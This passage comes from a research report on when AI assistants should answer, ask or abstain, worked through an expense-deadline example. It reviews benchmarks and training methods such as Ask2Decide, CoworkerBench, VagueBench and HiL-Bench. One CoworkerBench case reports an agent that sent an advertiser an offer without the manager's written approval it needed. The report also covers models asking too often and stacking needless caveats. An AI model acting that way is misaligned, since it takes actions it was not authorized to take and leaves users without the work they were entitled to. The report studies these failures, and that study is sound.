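Searching first looks best, but its advantage over asking straight away is only 0.09 points. That advantage disappears once about 3% of searches end with the assistant accepting a wrong document, such as the 2022 policy that allowed 14 days. Each wrong document lowers the score by 2.8 points, because an error worth −2 replaces a question worth 0.8. Staying below 3% is hard, given that the best model in the EnterpriseRAG tests refused in fewer than half of the cases where the documents fell short. An assistant can lower the risk by naming the document and its date and asking whether there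 is a newer one.

The 93% threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a guess has to be right more than 98% of the time to beat asking. If it loses only 0.1, as when an employee writes "Hello" where the style guide prefers "Dear", 82% is enough. The threshold also falls when asking is more disruptive. If the only person who knows is busy and interrupting them loses 0.5 points, asking is worth 0.4, and a guess is better if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In an overnight job that nobody is watching, a question gets no reply and is worth −0.1, which is worse than abstaining.

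### When a conditional answer does better

A conditional answer works best when the assistant has found all the relevant rules and is missing only a fact that the user knows. Suppose it can see the current limits for employees and contractors but doesn't know which group the user belongs to. It can reply, "10 days if you're an employee, 5 if you're a contractor." If reading the extra words lowers the reply's value by 0.05 and everyone picks the right figure, the reply is worth 0.95, compared with 0.8 for a clarifying question. The two options are worth the same if 5% of people pick the wrong figure, so people should be able to tell easily which condition applies to them.

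The case for a caveated answer is weaker when the assistant has found nothing and is guessing, as in "30 days is common, but check your firm's policy." Suppose 80% of employees then check the policy, which is worth 0.9 to each after subtracting 0.1 for the effort, and the rest rely on the 30 days, which is worth −0.8. The reply is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.56. If the assistant leaves out the figure and only points to the expense policy, those who check still get 0.9 and the others get 0, so the reply is worth 0.72.

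Under these assumptions, including the common figure does harm because some people remember the number and forget the caveat. The figure is worth including only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, which is also the threshold for giving it without a caveat. Pointing to the policy is better than asking for the document if fewer than 82% of users can supply it.

### How long to search, and when to ask

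The calculation allowed only one search. In practice, an assistant can search again with different words, or ask the user and keep searching while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyzes these choices mathematically for several AI agents that share one person's attention.

In their model, an agent doesn't know whether the missing information is in the records at all. Let *r* be the chance that it is, and *f* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. By Bayes' rule, after *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

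*r* *f* (1 − *f*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *f*)^*k*)

Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. For example, if *r* is 80% and *f* is 87.5%, the first search succeeds 70% of the time, as in the table. If it fails, a second search succeeds about 29% of the time, and if that also fails, a third succeeds about 5% of the time.

With the same point values, finding the rule is worth 0.2 more than asking for it. A second search therefore gains 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.058, which barely exceeds the 0.05 penalty for searching. A third search gains only about 0.01, so it isn't worthwhile. The assistant should search twice and then ask, but if the second search carries even a 0.3% risk of accepting a wrong document, it should ask after the first.

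The best time to ask also depends on what else the agent has to do. The paper describes two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both answers are company rules, and both agents have stopped to wait for them.

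In the model, each agent can continue with the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. An agent with a lot of such work can be better off asking early, because the person may reply before it finishes. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, in which case the person has only received a notification. An assistant in a short chat about expenses has little other work to do, so this advice matters more for agents on long tasks.

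When several agents rely on one person with limited time, a question that one agent could have settled by searching may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. The researchers prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always optimal. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with AI agents doing procurement tasks.

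In the model, every successful search and every human reply is correct. The researchers chose this to isolate the effect of timing, but it leaves out the risk of a wrong answer, which lowered the value of searching from 0.89 to 0.61. An organization with several versions of the same policy on file should therefore expect less benefit from searching than the model predicts.

### Answering first or asking first

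OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, generally favors answering. The model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill the gap from context or from trusted sources such as file searches, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear, it should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would improve the answer.

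This wording comes from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The August revision clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the advice on clarifying questions, but both revisions included smaller edits that aren't listed.

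The case for answering first is that many questions have an obvious reading, and a user can correct a wrong assumption faster than they can answer a question. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. OpenAI treats asking which Rochester they meant as a violation.

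Stating an assumption protects users well when it concerns something they know about themselves, such as which Rochester they meant or whether they're an employee or a contractor. It protects them much less when it concerns the rule itself, because an employee who reads "assuming your firm allows 30 days" can't tell whether the assumption is right.

OpenAI also gives examples where the model should not guess. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean, because the name fits teams in American baseball, American football and Japanese baseball. If the model has a stored memory that the user supports the San Francisco team, it can answer without asking. In another example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI counts both "I can't answer that" and a guess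 that the pill is ibuprofen as violations.

Of these examples, the pill bottle is most like the expense question. In both cases, the user doesn't know the answer but has access to the source, and a plausible guess could do harm, so an assistant without the expense policy should ask to see it.

OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The point values in the calculation follow the same order. It is debatable whether "30 days is common, but check" counts as wrong at a firm that allows 10, since the sentence may be true of firms in general, but an employee who files on day 20 has missed the deadline either way.

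*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models, gives less detailed advice on this point. It says Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but should not ask more than necessary on simple agentic tasks, where it acts with tools rather than only replying. The document also lists unnecessary caveats as a fault and warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

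Under their honesty standards, however, Claude should be calibrated, which means it should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. A model that has recognized that the limit depends on the firm would break this standard by answering "30 days" without qualification. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

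In one exercise from the constitution, Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because its choices work more like policies than individual decisions. Askell and colleagues apply this to potentially harmful requests, such as which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, but it also fits questions about local rules especially well. If 1,000 employees of different firms asked about expense claims, and 30 days was right at 40% of the firms, an unqualified "30 days" would mislead 600 of them.

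The two companies differ mainly in emphasis, and both allow an assistant to combine a partial answer with a question. For the expense question, the case for asking is stronger because the guess is unreliable, the employee can't tell from reading it whether it is right, and asking for the policy takes little effort. Answering first is better when the user would notice a wrong assumption, when the difference between firms hardly matters, or when nobody is available to reply.

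Another of OpenAI's examples covers that last situation. A developer asks for a piece of code in another programming language and wants only code in return. The model should state in a comment its assumption about where the code will run, rather than asking, because a question would violate the requested format.

Operators can also change how readily a model asks. OpenAI's advice on clarifying questions is a guideline, the lowest of its five levels of instruction, so an operator can override it. A firm that runs an internal help desk could instruct the assistant to ask for the policy whenever a search finds nothing current. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, and developers can try to train models not to ask too many questions.

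### Whether a reply contains the missing fact

The calculation assumed that an employee's reply contains the rule. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested what people leave out. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. An AI agent makes a plan for an operator who knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. A program works out the best possible plan and scores the agent's plan against it.

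In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records show that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. A good agent would ask about vehicle 1's return time and could skip the question for vehicle 2.

Tang and colleagues measure the value of a question by *regret*. Each plan has a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret of not knowing a fact is:

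regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it does)

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is zero and there is no reason to ask. This can be true even when the answer affects the outcome. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

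In the case of the expense claim, an employee who has all the receipts can file today, whether the limit is 10 days or 30. An employee who is waiting two weeks for a hotel to send a receipt needs to know the limit to decide whether to file without the receipt or ask finance for an extension. The assistant should put more effort into finding the rule for the second employee.

Four leading models tested in the benchmark were poor at choosing what to ask a simulated operator. When the models received all the facts at the start, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of the tasks. When they had to ask for the missing facts, that rose to 58% to 98%. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, only slightly more than the 32% to 41% they uncovered of the facts that didn't.

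The benchmark's operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. Tang and colleagues introduced this rule to stop agents from collecting every fact with one question. It makes asking harder than it would be in most offices, where a colleague might well answer the vague question. Even there, a specific question is easier to answer and harder to misunderstand.

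The researchers also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% when an ordinary language model played the operator. Simulated users therefore make getting information from people look much easier than it is.

The 43% comes from replies to a wrong plan, and people probably do better when asked directly. If, pessimistically, the same share applied to the expense question, only 57% of replies would contain the rule, and the value of asking would fall from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.57 − 0.1, or about 0.41. Asking would still be far better than a guess that is right 40% of the time, but worse than one that is right more than 80% of the time. This also assumes that the assistant notices when a reply omits the rule.

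Some of the results favor answering first. In the sessions with people, the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out 32.9% of the time. This fell to 7.6% after the operator rejected bad plans and the agent revised them up to twice. Answering first and correcting later can therefore work well when somebody can recognize a bad answer. The operators could recognize one because they had the missing facts, but the employee doesn't know the limit.

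### When someone else has the answer

The user isn't always the right person to ask. An employee can paste in the expense policy, but only the finance team can approve a late claim. An agent that works with several colleagues has to find out who has the authority to decide, then wait for that person's answer before it acts.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) puts AI agents in simulated organizations for a working day. Each agent has a job, an inbox, a calendar and a folder of files, and other language models play its coworkers. The 100 tasks span 60 occupations. They are technically easy, but it is hard to know what to decide, promise or share, and when to wait for someone else.

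In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent has to update the schedule and deal with an advertiser that has lost its slot. It may not offer the advertiser a replacement until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The agent could have learned this from the advertiser's contract, which was in its files. So it needed to look up the contract to find out who had to approve the offer, then get that person's answer before writing to the advertiser.

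The researchers ran the task three times with Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study. It passed every check in one run, but in the other two it offered the airtime without the manager's approval. In one of those two, it later tried to take the offer back, but the email had already reached the advertiser.

Astra succeeded at least once in three tries on 84.0% of tasks, but all three times on only 50.0%. The agents in the study passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. With more reasoning, failures to take a required action fell by 30%, but failures to hold back from a forbidden one fell by only 10%. This is consistent with earlier studies, in which reasoning had a weak effect on abstention. Reviewing the work afterward isn't a dependable remedy either. When the researchers asked five models to grade completed runs without the list of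 checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs.

The failure rates are probably higher than in an ordinary office, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also had 54 professionals do the same workdays. The average agent outperformed the professionals on everything except discretion, so the problem is not unique to AI.

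The airtime example shows why an assistant should be more willing to ask before it acts than before it answers. An employee can check an answer before relying on it, but a promise to a customer takes effect as soon as the customer reads it, and the firm may have to pay for a mistake, as Air Canada did. In the calculation, sending the offer is a guess with a penalty of perhaps 10 points, so the agent would need to be more than 98% sure that the manager would approve to justify sending it without waiting.

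### Wording the reply

A good reply to the expense question names the missing document, asks one question that the employee can answer, and gives whatever advice holds under any limit. Many replies have a caveat but none of these. For example:

> You typically have 30 days from the date of the expense to submit a claim through your company's expense system, and it helps to keep your receipts. Policies can vary, so it's best to check with your employer if you're unsure.

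The caveat at the end is accurate but does little good. By that point, the employee has a specific number and no longer feels unsure. "Check with your employer" also doesn't tell them what to look for. A better reply would be:

> Your company sets this deadline, and I can't see its expense policy. I'd file today if you have your receipts, because some companies allow only a week or two. If you need more time, could you paste the part of the policy about deadlines? Your finance team should have a copy.

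This reply leaves out the 30-day figure, so an employee who reads only part of it won't get the wrong number. The advice to file today is sound whether the limit is 10 days or 30, and even if it has already passed. To answer the question, the employee needs only one piece of text, which they can get. Answering a list of questions about their country, role and type of expense would take longer than opening the policy.

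The wording should change with what the assistant can see, as these examples show.

| What the assistant has | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| This year's policy, and the asker is an employee | You have 10 days, according to this year's expense policy. |
| The current rules for employees and contractors, but not the asker's status | You have 10 days if you're an employee and 5 if you're a contractor. |
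| Only the 2022 policy | The 2022 policy allows 14 days, but it may be out of date. Is there a newer version you can share? |
| No policy, in a guide for new staff that it is writing overnight | The expense policy sets the deadline. I didn't have access to it, so I have left the number of days blank. |

When the model can see the policy and the policy clearly applies, the reply should be short. A warning that policies vary would only make the employee doubt a correct answer.

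The employee's reply doesn't always contain the answer. If they paste a page about hotel rates, the assistant should say that the page doesn't give the deadline and ask for the section on submitting claims. It should also check the date and scope of whatever they paste, as it would for a document it found itself, because an employee can have an old copy of the policy.

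## Training a model to ask or abstain

The simplest way to get replies like these is to put an instruction in the prompt. Prompts make models ask more often, but do much less to make them ask at the right times. Training has improved both frequency and timing more than prompting has. However, most of this training teaches models to ask users for facts they already know, whereas an employee who asks about an expense deadline doesn't know it.

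### What prompting alone achieves

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested seven models on VagueBench, a collection of real requests to a commercial assistant. Each request has a complete version, an *intent-vague* version that hides what the user wants done, and a *fully vague* version that leaves little more than the topic. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, asked a question on at most 11% of the vague requests.

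The researchers then told the open model Qwen3.5-27B in its prompt that it could ask a question when necessary. Its ask rate on intent-vague requests rose from 1.6% to 38.4%, but it also asked on 42.8% of the complete requests. The prompt made the model ask more often without helping it identify which requests needed a question.

He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, gave seven models detailed rules for when to ask for clarification. Their test includes questions that look ambiguous but aren't, such as "When are the services of this division available?" from a user who has already named their division. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 93% of the ambiguous questions, but also 52% of those the conversation had settled. GPT-4o flagged 48% of the ambiguous questions and 8% of the settled ones. Under the same rules, GPT-5.6 Sol asked too often and GPT-4o too rarely, so an operator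 who switches models should test the prompt again.

Prompting worked much better on the maths problems with a deleted premise, but the gap in the expense question is harder to notice.

### Judging a question by what follows it

Developers commonly train assistants on preferences. A person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred reply more likely. A clarifying question tends to lose these comparisons because it doesn't yet give the user an answer.

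Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, addressed this by simulating the user's reply to the clarifying question, having the model answer using that reply, and basing the preference on the final answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" could refer to any of three films, each represented by one simulated user. A direct answer about the 1982 film satisfies only one user, while asking which film they mean can satisfy all three. Asking is therefore preferred despite the extra turn.

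*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced action-based contrastive self-training, which starts from conversations labelled with the right action, either asking or answering. Each training pair contrasts a reply that takes the right action with one that takes the wrong action. The model also writes its own replies during training. A reply that takes the wrong action becomes the rejected half of the pair. If the reply takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as a good example only if the conversation ends well.

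Both methods reward a question for its consequences, as the value calculation for the expense question did. But running a simulated user throughout training takes a lot of computation, and a single judgment at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which question helped. Zhang and colleagues designed their method to avoid both problems.

### How VagueBench hides information

The researchers began with over 100,000 requests and kept 4,930 that contained everything an assistant needed. They then made the vague versions in three steps:

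1. Language models listed what each request asked for and the details it gave, on average 1.4 goals and 4.6 details.
2. For the intent-vague version, a model blurred the words that state the task and kept the details. "Summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "work on this article, five bullet points".
3. For the fully vague version, the model also removed most of the details, leaving a phrase of about five to ten words or word fragments.

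In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and preferably with a private room. The fully vague version is "Palo Alto Japanese food". Since the researchers know which details they removed, they can count how many a model recovers.

Another language model plays the user and has the complete request. It reveals a detail only when a question matches it, so "What's your budget?" gets the $120. A question that matches nothing gets a reply such as "you decide for me". The conversation ends when the questioning model answers the request, has recovered every detail, or has taken ten turns.

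The design makes the low ask rates look worse than they are, for two reasons. A reply that lists some restaurants and then asks about the budget counts as an answer, although many users would like it. Also, the two graduate students who agreed that at least 96% of the vague requests needed a question saw the complete version alongside each vague one, so they already knew what was missing.

The filter also dropped requests that depended on attached files or earlier messages. This made the hidden information easy to define, but it excluded cases where the answer is in a document.

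### How DialogGRPO rewards a question

Zhang and colleagues' training method, DialogGRPO, takes its name from *group relative policy optimization*, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. It prepares all the conversations in advance:

1. For each vague request, a separate model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions.
2. The simulated user answers each one, and the program records which new facts the answer reveals.
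3. The program repeats this from each new state and merges conversations that have reached the same set of facts. The result is a map of possible conversations.
4. Each question gets a reward for the facts it reveals now and for how well conversations go after it.
5. Training raises the probability of each question by an amount that depends on how its reward compares with those of the alternatives at the same point.

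The reward in step 4 is:

reward = *α* × min(new facts, cap) + average over later conversations of (final coverage − *λ* × number of questions)

*Coverage* measures how well the final answer matches the full list of goals and details, with deductions for omissions and unsupported additions. The constant *α* sets the bonus for each new fact, and *λ* sets the penalty for each further question. The cap stops one very productive question from dominating. A question that reveals nothing gets the average later value at that point, minus *λ*.

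In step 5, the program calculates a score for each question by subtracting the group's average reward from the question's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The training weight is the exponential of this score divided by a constant, *β*. The table shows a worked example for the restaurant request, with invented values of 0.1 for *α*, 0.05 for *λ* and 1 for *β*.

| Question | New facts | Later value | Reward | Training weight |
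|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's your budget? | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| What's the occasion, and what's your budget? | 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Do you like sushi? | 0 | None of its own | 0.575 | 0.3 |

Training would push more than 11 times as hard toward the second question as toward the third. Removing the later value from the reward lowered coverage by 0.06 to 0.07, and removing the other part, the bonus for immediate facts, lowered the number of facts the model recovered per turn by up to 0.08.

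### What the training achieved

The next table shows Qwen3.5-27B's ask rate under each method. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* is an existing method that uses extra computation at answer time to choose questions. Imitation training used only the highest-scoring conversations from the map.

| Method | Intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt or training | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
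| Prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Imitation training | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Training made the model ask about vague requests far more often than complete ones, which the prompt had failed to do. It also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, whose ask rates rose from about 1% to 77% and 82% on the two vague sets. Qwen's scores on six general tests, including maths and coding, stayed the same or improved slightly.

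Imitating good example conversations was enough to produce most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues credit DialogGRPO's comparisons for how rarely the model asks questions about complete requests. They expect the comparisons to suppress asking when every question would gain little. The formula doesn't obviously do this, because it gives each of several equally poor questions a weight of 1. Imitation alone had already kept the ask rate on complete requests to 6.4%.

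The ask rates also make the benefit to the final answers look clearer than it is. Coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on intent-vague requests and from 0.38 to 0.67 on fully vague ones, but it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where no information was missing. Much of the gain on intent-vague requests may therefore come from a change in how the model writes answers. The larger gain on fully vague requests is better evidence that asking helped.

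The skill transferred only weakly to AmbigQA, the collection that includes "Who played Annie?" On ambiguous questions there, Qwen's ask rate rose from 1.1% to 16.3%, and that of another trained model, Gemma3-27B, rose from 1.1% to 34.4%. Combined with the models' overall scores, these rates imply that when the models asked, the item was ambiguous roughly two-thirds of the time. In Su and Cardie's sample of the same collection, 57.5% of items were ambiguous. If the full set has a similar mix, a model that asked at random would have done almost as well.

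The expense question is more like "Who played Annie?" than "Palo Alto Japanese food", because it is grammatical and specific and has an obvious answer. A model trained on VagueBench might still answer "30 days".

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is cooperative and that the gains are probably an upper limit. Tang and colleagues found that real people often leave out the fact that matters. For local rules, the simulated user is also unrealistic because it can state every hidden fact when asked, so a model learns to ask for the fact rather than the document that contains it.

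### Gaps that appear during the work

The information VagueBench hides is missing from the start of the conversation. In longer tasks, an agent often discovers a gap only after opening a file or running a query. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks around such gaps in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, half in software engineering and half in database queries.

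Each task contains several *blockers*, which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Many involve local definitions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick", and another is about "overcrowded" schools, a term that neither the request nor the database defines. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague gives the missing information if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

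To check that agents had to explore to find the blockers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database or business rules. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore.

When given all the missing information, Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the information, it solved 39.3% and 9.4%. GPT-5.5 was the best model overall and solved 29% of all the tasks when it had to ask.

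The researchers score questions with ASK-F1, which combines *precision*, the share of questions that target a blocker, and *recall*, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Asking about everything is a poor strategy. An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

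ASK-F1 is awkward to train on directly because it gives one number at the end of a long task. Trinh and colleagues split it into parts, so the agent earns 0.3 points for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earns the share of blockers it found. The agent with 50 questions would get 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, while one that resolved the same four blockers with eight questions would get 1.6.

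These numbers still favor asking. In a task with four blockers, resolving a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of resolving one. If the penalty for an irrelevant question were 0.3 points, the threshold would be about 35%. A developer can set the penalty according to how busy the people answering are.

The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3 32B separately in each field, with 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though less than training in the same field did. This transfer is encouraging because a firm can't supply training examples for every kind of work, but 30 test tasks per field are too few to measure the gains precisely.

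HiL-Bench is closer than VagueBench to workplace questions, since its missing facts are often business rules that no search could find. But two of its design choices limit what a model can learn from it about local dependence. Every task has blockers, so the reward never favors asking nothing. Trinh and colleagues also rejected blockers that an experienced developer could resolve with a common default, such as three retries. They did this to prevent lucky guesses, but the expense question is hard precisely because a familiar default happens to be wrong.

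### Training a model to abstain

Asking is no use in an overnight job when nobody is available to reply, so a model also has to learn when to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. They compared three rewards. One rewarded only the right outcome, which was a correct answer or an appropriate abstention. Another also penalized length. The third penalized reasoning that continued after the model had noted the missing information:

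reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *correct* is 1 or 0, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and invents an answer, it scores 0.125. If it abstains after 40 sentences instead, it scores 0.625, and if it abstains after 12, it scores about 0.92.

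A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later, which would make *k* larger. The researchers checked and found that the models mentioned the gap at about the same point as before, or earlier.

All three rewards improved abstention, by about 15 to 18 percentage points on average. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points with the third reward, 2 with the outcome reward and 9 with the simple length penalty. The third reward also shortened the reasoning by 44%. Since the outcome reward worked too, penalizing surplus reasoning mainly saved computation.

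The result supports the explanation that models guess because training rewards guessing. The models abstained more once abstaining earned points, though a prompt warning that information might be missing also helped.

Li and Gu needed only one problem to train the model, the payphone problem with the missing rate. In each of ten training steps, the model generated 32 responses to the problem without the instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. A frozen copy of the model was given those responses along with that instruction. At each point in a response, the copy calculated the probability of each possible next word, and training moved the first model's probabilities toward the copy's. The model learned to behave as if it had the instruction, and nobody had to label an answer.

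After training, Qwen3 4B abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions in maths, history and science, compared with 47% before and 75% with the instruction alone. The same method with 1,120 varied examples reached only 77%. Li and Gu attribute the lower rate to the solvable problems in the larger set, which taught the model little because it and its copy already agreed on them.

Along with this gain, the model wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, compared with none before, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters abstained less often after training than it did with the instruction alone.

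One example was enough because the model could already detect missing premises. Li and Gu acknowledge that the method needs a copy of the model that responds to the instruction. If neither copy detects that an expense deadline depends on the firm, the training cannot transfer that ability from one to the other.

### Answer, ask or abstain

In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to answer if nothing is missing, ask if the user could supply what is missing, and abstain if no reply from the user would help. In one of Baidya's examples, a user asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The visible material contains the correct rule, which requires two years of service, but not how long the user has worked. The system finds the rule and answers yes, although the user has worked for only 14 months.

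The training data came from four public collections. ShARC contains questions about short passages of government policy, and many of the questions depend on the asker's circumstances. ContractNLI contains confidentiality agreements, along with statements that each agreement supports, contradicts or doesn't mention. The other two contain questions about Wikipedia articles. Baidya trained Mistral 7B on 9,000 examples in which the model had to explain its reasoning and then name an action.

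The trained model averaged an F1 of 55.6% across the three actions, compared with 35.3% for the best of three systems that used an untrained model. It did well on answering (71.2%) and fairly well on abstaining (63.4%), but poorly on asking (32.6%). The comparison is rough because the systems were evaluated on different tests. According to the abstract, training also reduced invented answers to 33.8%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to one of the untrained systems.

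Even these scores are probably too high, because the input partly reveals which action is right. Each input includes a list of missing facts. For most of the data, another model wrote that list and was instructed to leave it empty whenever the correct action was to answer.

Some of the examples also train the model to ask users for the answers to their own questions. In one, the user asks how an album sold, and the model learns to reply, "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?"

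### Training data for locally dependent questions

A training set for local dependence could take one question, keep its wording fixed and change only the documents that the model can see. The correct response then depends on the documents alone, so the model can't get by on surface signs such as "our". For "How long do I have to file an expense claim?", the versions could look like this:

| What the model can see | Correct response |
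|---|---|
| The firm's current expense policy | The limit, with no caveat |
| No documents | Say that the firm sets the limit, and ask for the policy |
| The firm's policy on hotel rates | Say that this policy doesn't give the deadline, and ask for the expense policy |

Each version prevents a shortcut that the other two would leave open. A model trained only on examples without the policy would learn to ask every time. A model trained on just the first two versions could learn to answer whenever there is a document and ask whenever there isn't, and adding the hotel policy forces it to read the document.

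The training set also needs questions that can be answered from public information, with no document attached. For example, when asked how long GDPR gives a company to report a data breach, the model should simply answer "72 hours". Without such questions, a model could learn that it must always have a document before it answers.

The limits in the policies should vary from one invented firm to another. If most were 30 days, a model could do well by guessing that figure. If none were, it might learn to avoid answering 30 even when the policy gives that limit.

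When the policy is absent, the simulated employee should say "I don't know" if the model asks for the deadline, but should paste the policy, which contains the answer, if the model asks for it. Sometimes the employee should paste the wrong page or an old version, so that the model learns to check what it receives.

Researchers have tried several parts of this design, and the closest match for the first two versions is a pair of one-example training runs by Li and Gu. They trained Qwen3 4B on a prompt about "an unspecified policy" with missing criteria, and separately on a prompt that stated the policy in full. The first run raised abstention on their test from 47% to 74%, and the second raised it only to 50%, so the change came from the missing information rather than the topic of policies. But the test questions covered maths, history and science, so the result doesn't show whether the model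 would handle a firm's policy correctly.

PassiveQA's contract examples resemble the version with an irrelevant document. They teach a model to abstain when an agreement doesn't mention the subject of a question. Reading-comprehension researchers have used similar examples since at least SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 collection that pairs questions with passages that lack the answer. In both cases, though, the question is about the passage supplied, so the model doesn't have to recognize that the answer depends on a different document.

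Work by He and colleagues gives the best evidence that contrasting examples matter. Their dataset, ClariEdge, contains about 3,900 conversations, including 821 *hard negatives*, where a question looks ambiguous but the conversation makes its meaning clear. A model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on this dataset, classified 96.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the best prompted model. When the researchers left out the hard negatives, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply.

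ClariEdge used the same trained model before retrieval, with only the conversation, and after it, with the passages found. This would suit a workplace assistant, which may have to search before it can determine whether to ask. ClariEdge also trains the model to give conditional answers. When a question has only two or three possible readings, the reference reply contains a short answer for each, followed by a question about which one the user meant. A model with the limits for both employees and contractors in its context could reply in the same way.

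The accuracy figures call for some caution. The trained model scored 100% after retrieval, but it may have picked up differences in style, because annotators wrote the ambiguous questions specially while the clear ones came from existing conversations. The set also has no hard negatives after retrieval, such as two policies that seem to conflict until the reader notices that one applies only to contractors. When two of the researchers labelled a sample, they disagreed on 4 of the 20 hard negatives, so the boundary between clear and ambiguous questions is uncertain even for people.

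None of these studies trained a model on all three versions of the same question or used a simulated user who lacks the answer but can fetch the document. They also didn't train on superseded policies, where the model should give the old limit with its date and ask for a newer version. A firm could make such examples from its own archive by pairing each current policy with the one it replaced.

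## Testing whether a model recognizes local dependence

After training or prompting an assistant to ask for missing policies, a firm needs to check that it asks at the right times. Like the training data, a test can repeat the same question and change only the documents. Most published tests measure related abilities, such as whether a model notices a flaw in a document, notices that an attachment mentioned in the question is missing, or obeys a policy it already has. Their designs and mistakes can still help in building a test for local rules.

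### Policies that no model has seen

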